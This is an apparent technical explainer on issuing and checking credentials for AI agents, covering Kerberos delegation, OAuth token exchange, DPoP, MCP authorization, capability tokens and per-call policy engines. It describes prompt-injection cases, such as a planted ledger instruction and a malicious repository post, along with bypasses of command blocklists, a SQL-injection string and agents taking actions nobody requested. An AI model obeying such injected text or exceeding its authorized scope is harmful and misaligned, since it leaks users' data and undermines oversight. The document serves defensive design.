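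Constrained delegation also takes control away from the researcher. Microsoft acknowledges that the user does not request the delegation and cannot detect it. An administrator can mark a sensitive account so that no service may delegate its credentials, but this blocks delegation for every task.

A related extension, S4U2self, increases the risk. It lets a service obtain a ticket to itself in a user's name when the user has logged in by some other method, such as a web form. The KDC accepts the service's claim that the user logged in. If an administrator permits the agent service to use such tickets as evidence for constrained delegation, an attacker who controls it could request a ticket in the name of a researcher who never logged in. The attacker could then reach all four services in that researcher's name, unless the account is marked as sensitive.

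Since Windows Server 2012, the administrator of a back-end service has been able to decide which other services may access it on behalf of users, according to Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview*. The owner of the GPU cluster could thus exclude the agent service even if the owner of the database allowed it. The ticket can also show whether the user proved their identity to a trusted authority or the requesting service merely vouched for them. The cluster could refuse jobs when the service only vouched for the user.

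The agent service could also alter certified entries in the evidence ticket, such as group memberships, before returning it to the KDC, because it knows the key that protects them in the standard Kerberos container. Sorce and Yu (2016), in *Kerberos Authorization Data Container Authenticated by Multiple Message Authentication Codes (MACs)*, fix this with a second checksum, made with a key that only the KDC has. They also warn that certified entries may become a bearer token if an application takes them out of a ticket and uses them separately.

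### What an issuer for agents needs

The authorization server is the best starting point for the laboratory because it can limit operations as well as services. It could limit the agent's permissions for the whole task by putting restrictions in the ticket-granting ticket. Neuman notes that the holder of a restricted proxy for the ticket-granting service can obtain credentials for further services, all with the same restrictions. The agent could therefore request a ticket for the GPU cluster only when it needed one, and the original limits would still apply.

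For the example task, the restrictions might allow the agent to search the logs for run 812, read the results table, start up to three jobs from an approved list, and post in one channel. Each limit should apply only at the service it concerns. Otherwise the database would reject the ticket because it contains a rule about GPU jobs that the database can't interpret. To enforce the three-job limit, the cluster must also count the jobs the agent has started, because the ticket can't record that number.

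The issuer should also borrow the administrator's list from constrained delegation, as an outer limit on the services each kind of agent may reach. It should not copy the way constrained delegation names the caller, because the KDC issues the ticket in the researcher's name, so the database may be unable to tell the researcher's actions from the agent's. NIST already sees this problem when people give agents their passwords. Microsoft's KDC does add the delegating service to a list inside the PAC. Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation* explains that this list shows which services have acted for the user. The PAC list helps only if the database reads it, and it doesn't identify the individual agent if many agents run under one service account.

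A better ticket would name both the researcher and the agent, and the database would allow only actions that each is permitted to take. An agent working for a senior researcher would not gain the right to delete tables just because the researcher had it. Neuman's design already lets an access list require several principals together.

Most of the remaining work is in the services. Kerberos provides the field for restrictions but does not define common names for tables, GPU jobs or message channels. The laboratory would have to agree on those names with the operators of all four services, and each service would need code to enforce the restrictions.

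## How do today's systems issue short-lived credentials to agents?

Most systems that issue short-lived credentials to agents today use OAuth access tokens where Kerberos would use service tickets. An OAuth authorization server authenticates the agent and gives it a token that expires, works at one service and lists what the agent may do there. Because the token carries permission as well as identity, the server does the job of Neuman's authorization server as well as part of the job of Kerberos's key distribution center (KDC).

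OAuth leaves open how an agent proves its identity and how a service knows that a token belongs to the caller, so engineers combine it with other standards. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe one such combination that needs no new protocol. Their employers include OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business. The document is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has adopted the July 2026 text and is developing it under the name AIMS, so details may change.

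### Proving which program is asking

Suppose the laboratory's agent starts at 14:00 to investigate run 812 for a researcher. In Kerberos, it would need a long-term key to log in. SPIFFE replaces that secret with evidence about the program. An identity service checks facts such as the agent's machine, software image and launcher. If the facts match a rule, the service issues an identifier, such as spiffe://lab.example/agent/run-812, and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a key. The service renews the credential automatically while the agent runs.

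If the rule checks only the software image, all 1,000 agents will get the same identity, so the laboratory has to put something in the identifier that distinguishes each instance.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any credential, because injected text could cause it to reveal one. Instead, the harness, the conventional code that runs the model and makes its tool calls, holds the credentials.

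A SPIFFE credential can be a certificate, which the harness uses when it opens an encrypted connection. If a gateway ends that connection and opens a second one to the service, the service receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. In that case, the harness can sign each message so that the service can still identify the agent. SPIFFE also has a simpler token format, but it is a bearer credential.

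### Exchanging identity for an access token

The SPIFFE credential identifies the calling agent, but the results database must also check whom the agent works for and what it may do. The harness gets a token with this information from the authorization server through OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693). It sends the server a subject token, which represents the researcher who logged in when setting the task, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The harness also names the service it is requesting access to and the permissions it is requesting there, which OAuth calls scopes.

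The authorization server checks both credentials against its policy and returns a signed token. Its main fields might look like this:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The laboratory's authorization server | Who made the token |
| Subject | The researcher | Whose rights the agent is using |
| Actor | The SPIFFE identifier for run 812's agent | Who is making the calls |
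| Audience | The results database | The only service that should accept the token |
| Scope | results:read | What the agent may do there |
| Expiry | 14:10 | When the token stops working |
| Key fingerprint (optional) | A hash of the agent's public key | Which key the caller must hold |

The token names the researcher and the agent separately. Microsoft's constrained delegation does this only in a list that the database might not read. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the authorization server can issue a new token that names the sub-agent in the actor field and nests the first agent inside it. This gives investigators a record of the handovers, but a service that reads it has to trust the authorization server that wrote it, because the service can't check a signature from each agent.

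Attenuation also depends on the server. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, an August 2026 proposal from the network company Cloudflare, points out that token exchange can produce a narrower token, but the server's policy determines what it issues. A badly configured authorization server can therefore give a sub-agent more permissions than its parent had, which Neuman's chained proxies made cryptographically impossible.

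### Proving that the token belongs to the caller

Without DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession, RFC 9449), anyone who copies this token can use it at the results database until 14:10. DPoP makes the token sender-constrained by tying it to a private key that the harness holds. The harness generates a key pair and proves to the authorization server that it has the private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every call, the harness signs a proof containing the current time, a unique number, and the method and address of the request. The database checks that the signature matches the fingerprint and that the proof is fresh.

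A DPoP proof serves much the same purpose as a Kerberos authenticator. But the agent generates its own key pair and never shares the private key, so the database can't impersonate the agent.

Silverlock notes that the proof covers only a request's method and address, not its body, query parameters or tool arguments. This gap is bigger for agents than for ordinary web programs because an MCP server commonly receives all its calls at one address by the same method, with the tool's name and arguments in the message body. A proof for "read run 812" then covers the same information as a proof for "delete run 812". Encryption protects the message on the network, but a compromised gateway that can read the message could change its arguments without invalidating the proof. The message signatures that Kasselman and colleagues describe close this gap by also covering a digest of the content.

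### What an MCP server checks

If the laboratory puts the results database behind an MCP server, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. Servers that the agent reaches over the web should follow its OAuth rules. A server that runs locally on the agent's machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, and those are often long-lived keys.

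For web servers that use authorization, the procedure is as follows:

1. The agent's MCP client, which is part of the harness, sends a request without a token.
2. The server refuses it and tells the client which authorization server to use and which scopes the request needs.
3. The client asks that authorization server for a token and names the MCP server as the intended audience.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

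The example agent's tokens are therefore checked 600 times, whereas a Kerberos service might check a ticket only when a connection opens. These repeated checks matter more after July's changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), MCP no longer has sessions, so a server can't treat later requests as part of a conversation it has already approved.

The MCP server can do these checks alone if the token is a signed document. Some authorization servers instead issue opaque tokens, random strings that the MCP server can't interpret. It must then query the authorization server to find out what each string permits, so the laboratory again depends on a central service during the task.

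The MCP server must reject any token meant for another service and must not pass on the agent's token. If it forwarded that token to a storage system to fetch files, for example, a malicious or compromised storage system could use the token to query the results database as the agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the MCP server instead exchange the agent's token for a new one whose audience is the storage system.

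At 14:20 the agent may try to attach a note to the record of run 812 with a token that permits only reading. The server refuses the request and names the missing scope, results:write. The client can then request a new token that covers both reading and writing. This resembles asking the KDC for another ticket in the middle of a task, and it means the laboratory doesn't have to grant write access at the start in case the agent needs it. But MCP's procedure has clients keep the scopes they already had and includes no step for giving one back after use. An agent's token therefore tends to gain permissions as the task goes on. To limit this, the authorization server needs a task ceiling, which MCP does not define.

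The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also does not require proof of possession. Under the specification, clients send bearer tokens, and neither of MCP's two official authorization extensions adds DPoP. The laboratory can require DPoP on servers it runs, but can't assume that outside servers support it. In this respect MCP offers less protection than Kerberos, where a copied service ticket is useless without its session key.

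Many servers have not adopted even bearer tokens. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. The figures predate the current specification and count published code rather than use, so a few popular OAuth servers could handle more traffic than hundreds of neglected ones. Still, they show that publishing a standard had not yet changed what most developers built.

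An agent may also deal with many authorization servers. In Kerberos, the laboratory's agent always starts with the laboratory's own KDC. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that each MCP server can have a different authorization server, possibly in another organisation. A malicious authorization server might then try to obtain a credential that belongs to an honest one. The July rules require clients to record which server issued each credential and use it only with that server. When a reply includes its sender's name, clients must also check that it matches the name they expected.

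### Who gives consent

In the standard MCP procedure, the client opens a browser window and the user approves the access. In Kerberos, once a user has logged in, the KDC issues service tickets without asking the user to approve each one.

Approving access in a browser window works for a person connecting an assistant to their calendar. But in the laboratory, 25 agents start every minute and each needs four services, so researchers would have to approve 100 requests a minute if every agent needed its own approvals. NIST and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, are both concerned that people stop reading such requests.

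With one of MCP's two extensions, the agent authenticates as itself, without a user, and gets a token in its own name. This works for a nightly maintenance job, but the token doesn't identify a researcher whose rights the database could check.

The other extension, called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves consent from the user to the employer. It uses the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG (a JWT is a signed document containing fields like those in the table above). Suppose an outside company runs the laboratory's messaging service. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* gives the steps:

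1. The researcher logs in to the agent application through the laboratory's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The application keeps the resulting identity token.
2. The application asks the identity provider to exchange the identity token for an ID-JAG addressed to the messaging company.
3. The identity provider checks the laboratory's policy, for instance whether the researcher belongs to a group that may use the messaging service with agents. If so, it issues the ID-JAG.
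4. The messaging company's authorization server verifies the ID-JAG using the identity provider's published keys and returns an access token.
5. The agent uses that token to call the messaging service.

Like a Kerberos cross-realm ticket, the ID-JAG lets one organisation accept a login made at another. It also lets the laboratory decide in one place whether a user should have access to each outside service, a decision a Kerberos KDC normally doesn't make when it issues a cross-realm ticket.

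InfoQ (2026) reports that this layer determines whether a user may connect a client to a server and with what scope, but does not inspect the traffic afterwards. If an agent has permission to post messages, the identity provider won't detect the agent posting confidential results in the wrong channel. Ganesan adds that an ID-JAG is based on the user's login and carries no evidence about the agent's key or the machine the agent runs on.

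This design is closer to general use than the others that go beyond basic OAuth. In June, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that the MCP extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The underlying grant is still a draft in the IETF's OAuth working group, which built it on a more general draft for linking authorization across organisations (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

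### How the parts correspond to Kerberos

| Kerberos | Counterpart for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's long-term key | Evidence about the program and its machine | Nobody has to install a secret for each agent |
| Login to the KDC | SPIFFE for the agent, an identity provider for the user | The agent and the user have separate identities |
| Ticket-granting ticket | SPIFFE credential plus the user's identity token | Some services accept the SPIFFE credential directly |
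| Ticket-granting service | OAuth authorization server | It decides on permissions, and one agent may use several such servers |
| Service ticket | Access token | It carries scopes |
| Session key | DPoP key pair | It is optional, and the service never has the private key |
| Authenticator | DPoP proof | It also covers the method and address of the request |
| Authorization data | Scopes and structured permissions | Few shared names exist for tables, jobs or channels |
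| Cross-realm ticket | ID-JAG | The user's organisation applies its policy first |

The two systems also protect their credentials differently. The KDC encrypts a ticket with a key that it shares with the database, so the database could forge a ticket for itself. An OAuth server signs a token with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so any service can verify the token but none can forge one. With 50 services, the laboratory needs one published key instead of 50 shared secrets. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes how an administrator can set up this trust by recording the issuer's address at the service's authorization server. This requires no exchange of secrets, and the issuer can later replace its keys by updating the published list.

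Signed tokens are usually less private than Kerberos tickets. Only the KDC and the service can read the client's name and restrictions in a Kerberos ticket, but anyone who obtains a signed token can usually read it. A token in a log file can therefore reveal which researcher was investigating which experiment. The laboratory can avoid this by using opaque tokens, but then the services have to query the authorization server about them.

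Scopes are a weaker match for Neuman's restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the scopes in MCP as coarse-grained. The scope `results:read` lets an agent investigating run 812 read every other run too, as a Windows group would. OAuth has a format for finer permissions, Rich Authorization Requests, in which the laboratory could specify one run and one operation. Someone still has to turn "find out why last night's run failed" into a list of such permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but their draft does not give a method.

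### Limiting a token to one task

Several proposals try to fill that gap, and they disagree about who should write the limits.

In Cloudflare's design, a person writes them in advance. Silverlock proposes a task template for each kind of work. The laboratory's template for failed runs might contain the limits suggested earlier for run 812, with the run number filled in for each new agent. When an agent starts, the system keeps only the permissions in the template that both the researcher and the agent service already have. It then applies each resource owner's rules. If the researcher has no access to the GPU cluster, the agent can't start jobs there, even if the template allows it.

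A component called the Agent Identity Broker then issues a credential that names the agent, the researcher and the task. It expires no later than the task does, and it works only with a key that the harness holds. The agent can renew the credential, but renewal can't add permissions or extend the task's maximum duration. The laboratory needs one template for each kind of task, however many agents it starts.

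The broker resembles the issuer that the laboratory needs, because the task ceiling is fixed before the agent reads anything that could mislead it. Cloudflare also uses a separate engine to check each action. Silverlock presents the whole design as a reference architecture, not a detailed protocol. Token exchange and DPoP can supply the credential, but neither defines a task template, so an organisation has to build the template itself.

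AAuth gives the agent a larger role in setting the limits. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) replaces bearer tokens and shared secrets with a signature on every request. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) describes an optional addition in which the agent proposes what it intends to do, and a central authority approves and expands the proposal. The system then evaluates every later authorization against the approved mission. The agent could propose limits for an unusual task that no template covers. But if it has already read malicious text, the proposal may include permissions that an attacker wants, and the approver has to notice them. A template avoids this risk but refuses some legitimate work. The main draft, which had reached version 11 by September 2026, is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted.

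Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant addresses the narrower problem of registering thousands of agents. The company that hosts the agents signs a statement for each one, with its identifier and properties such as its team and role. A service that trusts the host accepts a new agent the first time it appears, without registering it. The statement in Carleton's example is valid for five minutes. The grant covers only agents acting on their own behalf, so it wouldn't be enough for the example agent, which works for a researcher. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, calls the draft exploratory and says it doesn't represent the company's plans.

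Transaction tokens limit what happens after a service has accepted a call. When the agent asks the GPU cluster to rerun one stage of run 812, the cluster's front end passes the request to a scheduler, a storage program and an accounting program. If it also passes along the agent's access token, anyone who finds that token in a crash report can start another job. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) has the front end exchange the access token for one that carries the identities and context of this one request between the internal programs. The new token can include the job's details, and nobody can use it to start a different job or change this job's size.

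This protects the cluster from leaks inside its own systems, but it doesn't limit the agent, which still has the broader access token and can send a second request. The draft is further along than the IETF's other drafts. Tulshibagwale and colleagues published version 11 in July 2026, and the OAuth working group has reached consensus on it and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension with separate fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it. The extension is an individual draft, and its May version was set to expire on 23 November 2026.

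### Keeping the keys in hardware

DPoP protects a stolen token only if the thief doesn't also have the key. When the harness keeps its key in ordinary memory or in a file, malicious software on the same machine may be able to copy both the key and the token. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, proposed in November 2026, keeps the keys in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip, and gives each agent a different key for each service.

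The researcher first signs a mandate with a passkey, a hardware-protected credential that many people now use instead of a password. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. When the agent tries to reach the results database, the harness requests a signature from the authenticator, a separate program. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs the request. The database verifies the signature, the mandate and evidence about how well the hardware protects the key, then issues a short-lived token with DPoP.

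The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, not from the model. If injected text sends the agent to an attacker's imitation of the database, the agent has no key for that address. If the agent asks to delete a dataset, the authenticator can send a description of that action to the researcher's phone. The researcher's approval covers only that deletion.

Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents. In one from 2025, a malicious post in a public code repository caused an agent to publish material from private repositories, using a single token with access to all of them. A mandate naming one repository would have contained the damage, but so would any other credential with the same limits. Hardware would have helped more against the Nx attack that year, in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines.

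Secure hardware prevents the signing key from being copied, but a manipulated agent can still request any signature that its mandate permits. Most desktop operating systems also can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat. Ganesan has not built a full version, and the predictions about the five incidents are judgements based on the design rather than test results.

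### Tokens that an agent can narrow itself

With token exchange, an agent must return to the authorization server each time it gives a sub-agent less access than its own. If each of the laboratory's 1,000 agents starts ten sub-agents during its 40 minutes, and each sub-agent needs four services, the server has to handle about 17 additional exchanges a second. It can manage that load, but no agent can delegate while the server is unreachable.

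A capability token identifies a resource and what its holder may do with it, and the holder can make a narrower version without contacting an issuer. Neuman's restricted proxies already worked this way. Macaroons do it more simply, using HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and computes a short code that nobody can produce without the key.

The results database starts with a secret key K and computes the code for a new macaroon. Each restriction then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

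- s₀ = HMAC(K, macaroon's identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read the results table only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "run 812 only")

The agent holds the identifier, the first restriction and s₁. To delegate, it adds the second restriction, computes s₂ and gives the sub-agent the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₁. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way. It can't remove "run 812 only", because the macaroon without that restriction needs s₁, which can't be computed from s₂. The database, which holds K, recomputes the whole chain and enforces every restriction in it.

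A basic macaroon is a bearer token. Checking it requires K, the same secret key used to create it, so the service usually issues its own macaroons or shares the key with an issuer it trusts. The second option brings back the shared secrets that public-key signatures had removed.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) uses public-key signatures for the chain of grants and needs no central issuer, even for the first grant. The user signs the first grant, and each agent signs the next one for a named recipient. A service can ask the caller to prove that it is that recipient. In the paper's example, a user gives a travel-planning agent a budget of $5,000, and the agent grants a flight-booking agent authority over $1,500. The airline verifies the signatures and checks that each grant is no wider than the one before.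 The airline must already have the user's public key on file, so services still have to register users, but not agents. Users are fewer and change less often.

Checking that a grant has narrowed requires knowledge of the subject. A service can easily tell that $1,500 is less than $5,000, but it needs its own rules to decide whether "summarise run 812" falls within "read the results table". The check also covers only one chain at a time. If the travel agent gives four sub-agents $1,500 each, every chain is valid, but the sub-agents can spend $6,000 in total. To prevent that, the services need a shared count of what the agents have spent, which requires some kind of central service. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that it is also very hard to withdraw a token that services verify offline.

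Zhou and Zhang describe AIP, a research design whose signed credentials bind delegated authority to specific calls. A sub-agent with such a credential for reading run 812 couldn't reuse it to read run 813. This is much more precise than a scope, but whoever creates the credential has to know what the call will be, so the design loses the main convenience of deciding permissions at the start.

Zhou and Zhang also describe CAPMAS, which combines macaroons with automatic scope selection based on the task's meaning. A language model may select the scopes. The macaroon stops sub-agents from widening the grant, but it can't narrow a grant that was too broad to begin with. If the model selects the whole results table for a task that needs only run 812, every sub-agent can receive access to the whole table.

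## How does a permission check on every call work?

A per-call check can refuse an action that the agent's token permits. For example, the laboratory's agent may hold a token for the whole results table while it investigates only run 812. A check that considers the task can refuse a request for run 813.

A permission check on every call follows the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires a system to check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They said this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must then update every remembered result when someone's permissions change.

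A ticket is a remembered result of an earlier permission check. Tickets are compatible with complete mediation because a server that inspects a ticket at every access does check every access, though it risks relying on an answer that is out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder treat "ticket-oriented" systems as a legitimate design, alongside "list-oriented" ones, in which each object has a list of authorized principals.

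They also advise designers to refuse access unless a rule permits it, because a legitimate user will soon complain about a missing permission, while nobody may notice a missing prohibition. A recent study of coding agents, described in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), supports this advice. Researchers used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands they had collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

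### Deciding and enforcing

In security engineering, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a call, and a policy enforcement point holds the call until it receives that decision, then allows or blocks it. A policy service is a decision point, while a tool server that keeps its own rules acts as both.

The enforcement point can sit in several places between the model and the data. Surapani and colleagues compare six:

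| Enforcement point | What it can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that take another route |
| Program that runs the agent | Steps of the task, sub-agents | Activity outside that program's framework |
| Wrapper around one tool | Arguments | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| Tool server or gateway | Resource, operation, token | The task, and any influence from untrusted text |
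| Sandbox or operating system | Files, processes, network | The purpose of a request |
| Service that holds the data | The final operation | Everyone except the holder of the credential |

An enforcement point near the data is harder to bypass than one near the model, but it has less information about the task and often none about why the agent wants the data. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of enforcement.

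### One database call from proposal to result

Suppose that at 14:20 the laboratory's agent has found an error in the logs and wants the results of run 812. In an arrangement based on Silverlock's design for Cloudflare, the harness enforces and a policy service decides:

1. The model proposes a call to read run 812 from the results table. So far, nothing has happened outside the harness.
2. The harness turns the proposal into a complete request, with separate fields for the operation, the table, the run number and the columns. It then freezes the request so that nothing can alter it.
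3. The harness sends the request to the policy service, along with the identities of the researcher, the agent and the task. It takes these identities from the credentials it holds, so the model can't change them.
4. The policy service checks that the researcher may read the table, that the task covers run 812 and that nothing since the start of the task has removed the permission.
5. If the answer is yes, the harness sends the frozen request to the database. If it is no, the harness tells the model that the call failed.
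6. The harness records the request, the decision and the outcome.

The harness must execute exactly the request that the policy service approved. Suppose the model gives the run number as the text "812 OR 1=1". If the software is poorly written, the policy service might parse only the 812 and approve the request, and the database program might then paste the full text into its query and return every run, because 1 always equals 1. The harness can prevent this mismatch by accepting only a number in that field and sending the database the same number that the policy service checked.

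### When something changes after the check

The things a request refers to can change even when the request itself is frozen. Suppose the agent asks the GPU cluster to run a script, and the policy service inspects the script and approves the request. If another program replaces the file before the job starts, the cluster runs code that nobody checked. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The laboratory could prevent it here by putting a digest of the script in the request and having the cluster compare the digest with the file just before running it.

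Agents often have such flaws because they plan from what they have read and act later. On a 66-task benchmark that Rashidi cites, three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. Another study found that ten open-source browser agents had the problem because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. Before version 1.0.111, Anthropic's Claude Code had a related flaw that let it run a project's code in an untrusted directory before the user had said whether they trusted the project.

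Tool descriptions cause the same problem over a longer period. An agent may check an MCP tool's description when it first discovers the tool and then rely on it for every later call, even if the tool's operator has since changed what the tool does. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying each approval to the tool's version and a digest of its description, and reviewing the policy when either changes.

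### The case for deciding at each call

Supporters of per-call checks argue that permission applies to a specific operation, which can't be judged properly until the agent proposes it. Surapani and colleagues say that two histories matter at the time of the call. The first is the chain of people and agents who passed on authority, which a good ticket can record. The second is the series of documents and tool results that led the agent to propose the action, which begins only after the issuer has granted the ticket. In their example, an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A policy may reasonably allow either action alone but forbid sending the email after reading the file.

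The speed of agents is another reason to check permissions before each call. Silverlock points out that an agent with access to a database and the internet can read a table and send it out before monitoring designed for people reacts. Only a check before the call can prevent the theft, though a log helps investigators afterwards.

Four kinds of fact become available at the time of the call:

| Fact | Example in the laboratory | Could the ticket have covered it? |
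|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Which run and which columns | Yes, if someone set the limit in advance |
| Recipient | The team's channel or an outside address | Yes, if someone listed the allowed recipients |
| Amount | Ten rows or a million | It can set a maximum but can't keep a running total |
| Earlier reads | Whether the agent has seen unpublished results | No |

A server can apply the limits in the first two rows from the ticket, without a policy service, so those rows are a weaker argument against tickets than they seem. The messaging service can't apply a limit that depends on earlier reads this way, because a ticket issued at 14:00 doesn't contain what the database returned at 14:20. Some component has to keep a record across all four services and check it before each call.

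A check at every call is also of little use unless it compares the action with the task. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs in which researchers gave agents harmless tasks and counted the actions that nobody had requested. When they removed the sentence in the prompt that stated the authorized scope, Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agents had permission for all these actions, so a check that only confirmed whether an agent may use a tool would have allowed every one.

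### Google's Beyond Zero

Google's proposal, *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026), uses AI to make that comparison. It is a successor to BeyondCorp, the model Google introduced in 2014 to stop companies from trusting a request merely because it came from inside their network. BeyondCorp checks whether a person on a particular device may use an application, while Beyond Zero checks whether a person or agent may perform one action on one resource, such as opening a single document.

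In this design, administrators write static policies that set a baseline for security and compliance. Above this baseline, a reasoning engine evaluates the action based on what the caller normally does, what work they have been assigned and how sensitive the data is. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. Valente and Zalewski keep the static policies because a system that relied entirely on AI judgement would be hard to verify.

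In an example comparing BeyondCorp with Beyond Zero, an imaginary agent called SalesGenie, which may read sales reports, tries to open a highly confidential planning document. BeyondCorp lets the agent and its user in because both have valid credentials. Beyond Zero also considers that the user works only on financial-services accounts in one region, that only the strategy and finance teams normally use the document, and that the user has recently tried to reach other unrelated data. A policy requires a matching work assignment for data this sensitive, and the user has none. The user must therefore confirm that they intended the access and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If the user fails these challenges and a slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system restricts the user's access more broadly, usually without waiting for a person to decide.

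At the moment of access, the engine mostly compares facts that AI has prepared in advance from personnel records, project assignments and the documents themselves. More complex analysis, such as detecting that someone is opening 500% more files than their colleagues, can take minutes and affects later decisions. Preparing facts in advance saves time, but even a static policy may then depend on an AI system's earlier classification. If that system labels the planning document as routine, the rule for highly confidential data does not apply.

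Little performance data has been published. Valente and Zalewski write that agents have created a need to authorize tens of millions of actions a second, and say their own architecture can handle thousands of decisions a second. They don't report any measured delay or how often the engine wrongly allows or refuses an action. In *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), Google's security executives report better detection of misuse from early internal deployments, but they also give no numbers and promise implementation data in later papers. In InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news report on the reaction, Canva's security manager Kane Narraway calls the paper aspirational and notes that Google has not built all the components.

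The same report quotes practitioners who object that access control should give predictable answers, and AI does not. The static baseline partly answers this objection, because a mistaken AI judgement can't override it. But Valente and Zalewski also expect the engine to skip some challenges when it rates the risk as low. Wrongly skipping a challenge would remove a safeguard, so the objection still applies there.

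Google's cloud customers can already preview a simpler form of AI judgement, in which a second language model checks each call that an agent's model proposes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). The call must fit both the user's request and the company's rules, which staff write in plain language. In Google's example, a rule lets a finance agent send unreleased results only to company addresses, so the second model allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. If hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to try to delete some drafts, the second model blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

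Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial in which they don't block anything. The judge's only inputs are the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so if a rule depends on the date of an earnings announcement, someone has to put that date in the agent's instructions.

### Cloudflare's Access Engine and Trust Ratchet

Silverlock objects to relying on inferred intent, because text that misleads the agent can also mislead whatever judges the agent. Cloudflare's design relies more on limiting what the agent can do, which leaves less to judge. Its Access Engine checks each action against the ceiling set by the task template and refuses any that exceed it.

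The Trust Ratchet then lowers the limit as the task proceeds. An administrator decides in advance which events count as sensitive and which permissions each one removes. The system applies each removal to the whole task, including sub-agents, and never restores a permission while the task is running.

Silverlock's example is a finance agent that runs every night. It fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Its ceiling also allows it to open a support case with the processor. The administrator has marked the report as protected, so the following happens when it arrives:

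1. The harness holds the report back from the model.
2. The ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk, leaving only the two ledgers and the finance channel.
3. The harness and the network controls stop using the old permissions, clear any decisions they had saved and confirm the change.
4. The harness gives the report to the model.

One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do this, the harness blocks the attempt, even though the original ceiling allowed support cases. The network controls also block any attempt by the agent to connect directly to the support desk.

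Data could leak through the finance channel if the agent could write anything there. A trusted program therefore checks and stores a structured summary with a status and totals but no free text. The agent can only tell the messaging tool to post that summary.

The restrictions must take effect before the model receives the report, because otherwise the model could send a message in between. For the same reason, the harness withholds the report if any confirmation is missing. This makes the protection stricter but adds another way for the task to stall.

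An operator can list which permissions each event removes and test whether the system removes them, which is harder with an AI judge. Silverlock regards the two approaches as compatible, since a low ceiling on permissions leaves a reasoning engine like Google's with fewer actions to assess. The ratchet still depends on someone classifying data correctly, and it can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

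It also makes the order of legitimate work matter. Suppose the laboratory requires all of an agent's outside connections to close once it reads unpublished results. An agent that reads them at 14:20 can't look up a public bug report at 14:25, though it could have done so at 14:15. To continue, the agent needs a newly authorized task, which starts with the same restrictions if it receives the unpublished results.

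### Delay and dependence on the policy service

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's policy service, which stores permissions and answers checks for services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system, which predates today's agents, handled up to 4.2 million checks a second during one week in December 2018, about 17,000 times the example laboratory's load. It ran on more than 10,000 servers and kept copies of its data in more than 30 locations.

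For checks that could use local copies of the data, Pang and colleagues report these peak response times for that week:

| Share of checks answered | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% | Within 3 milliseconds |
| 95% | Within 11 milliseconds |
| 99% | Within 20 milliseconds |
| 99.9% | Within 93 milliseconds |

At 3 milliseconds each, 600 checks would add less than two seconds to the agent's 40-minute task. At 93 milliseconds each, they would add less than a minute. These figures exclude network time between the calling service and Zanzibar, but the delay would still be small for an agent that makes one call every four seconds.

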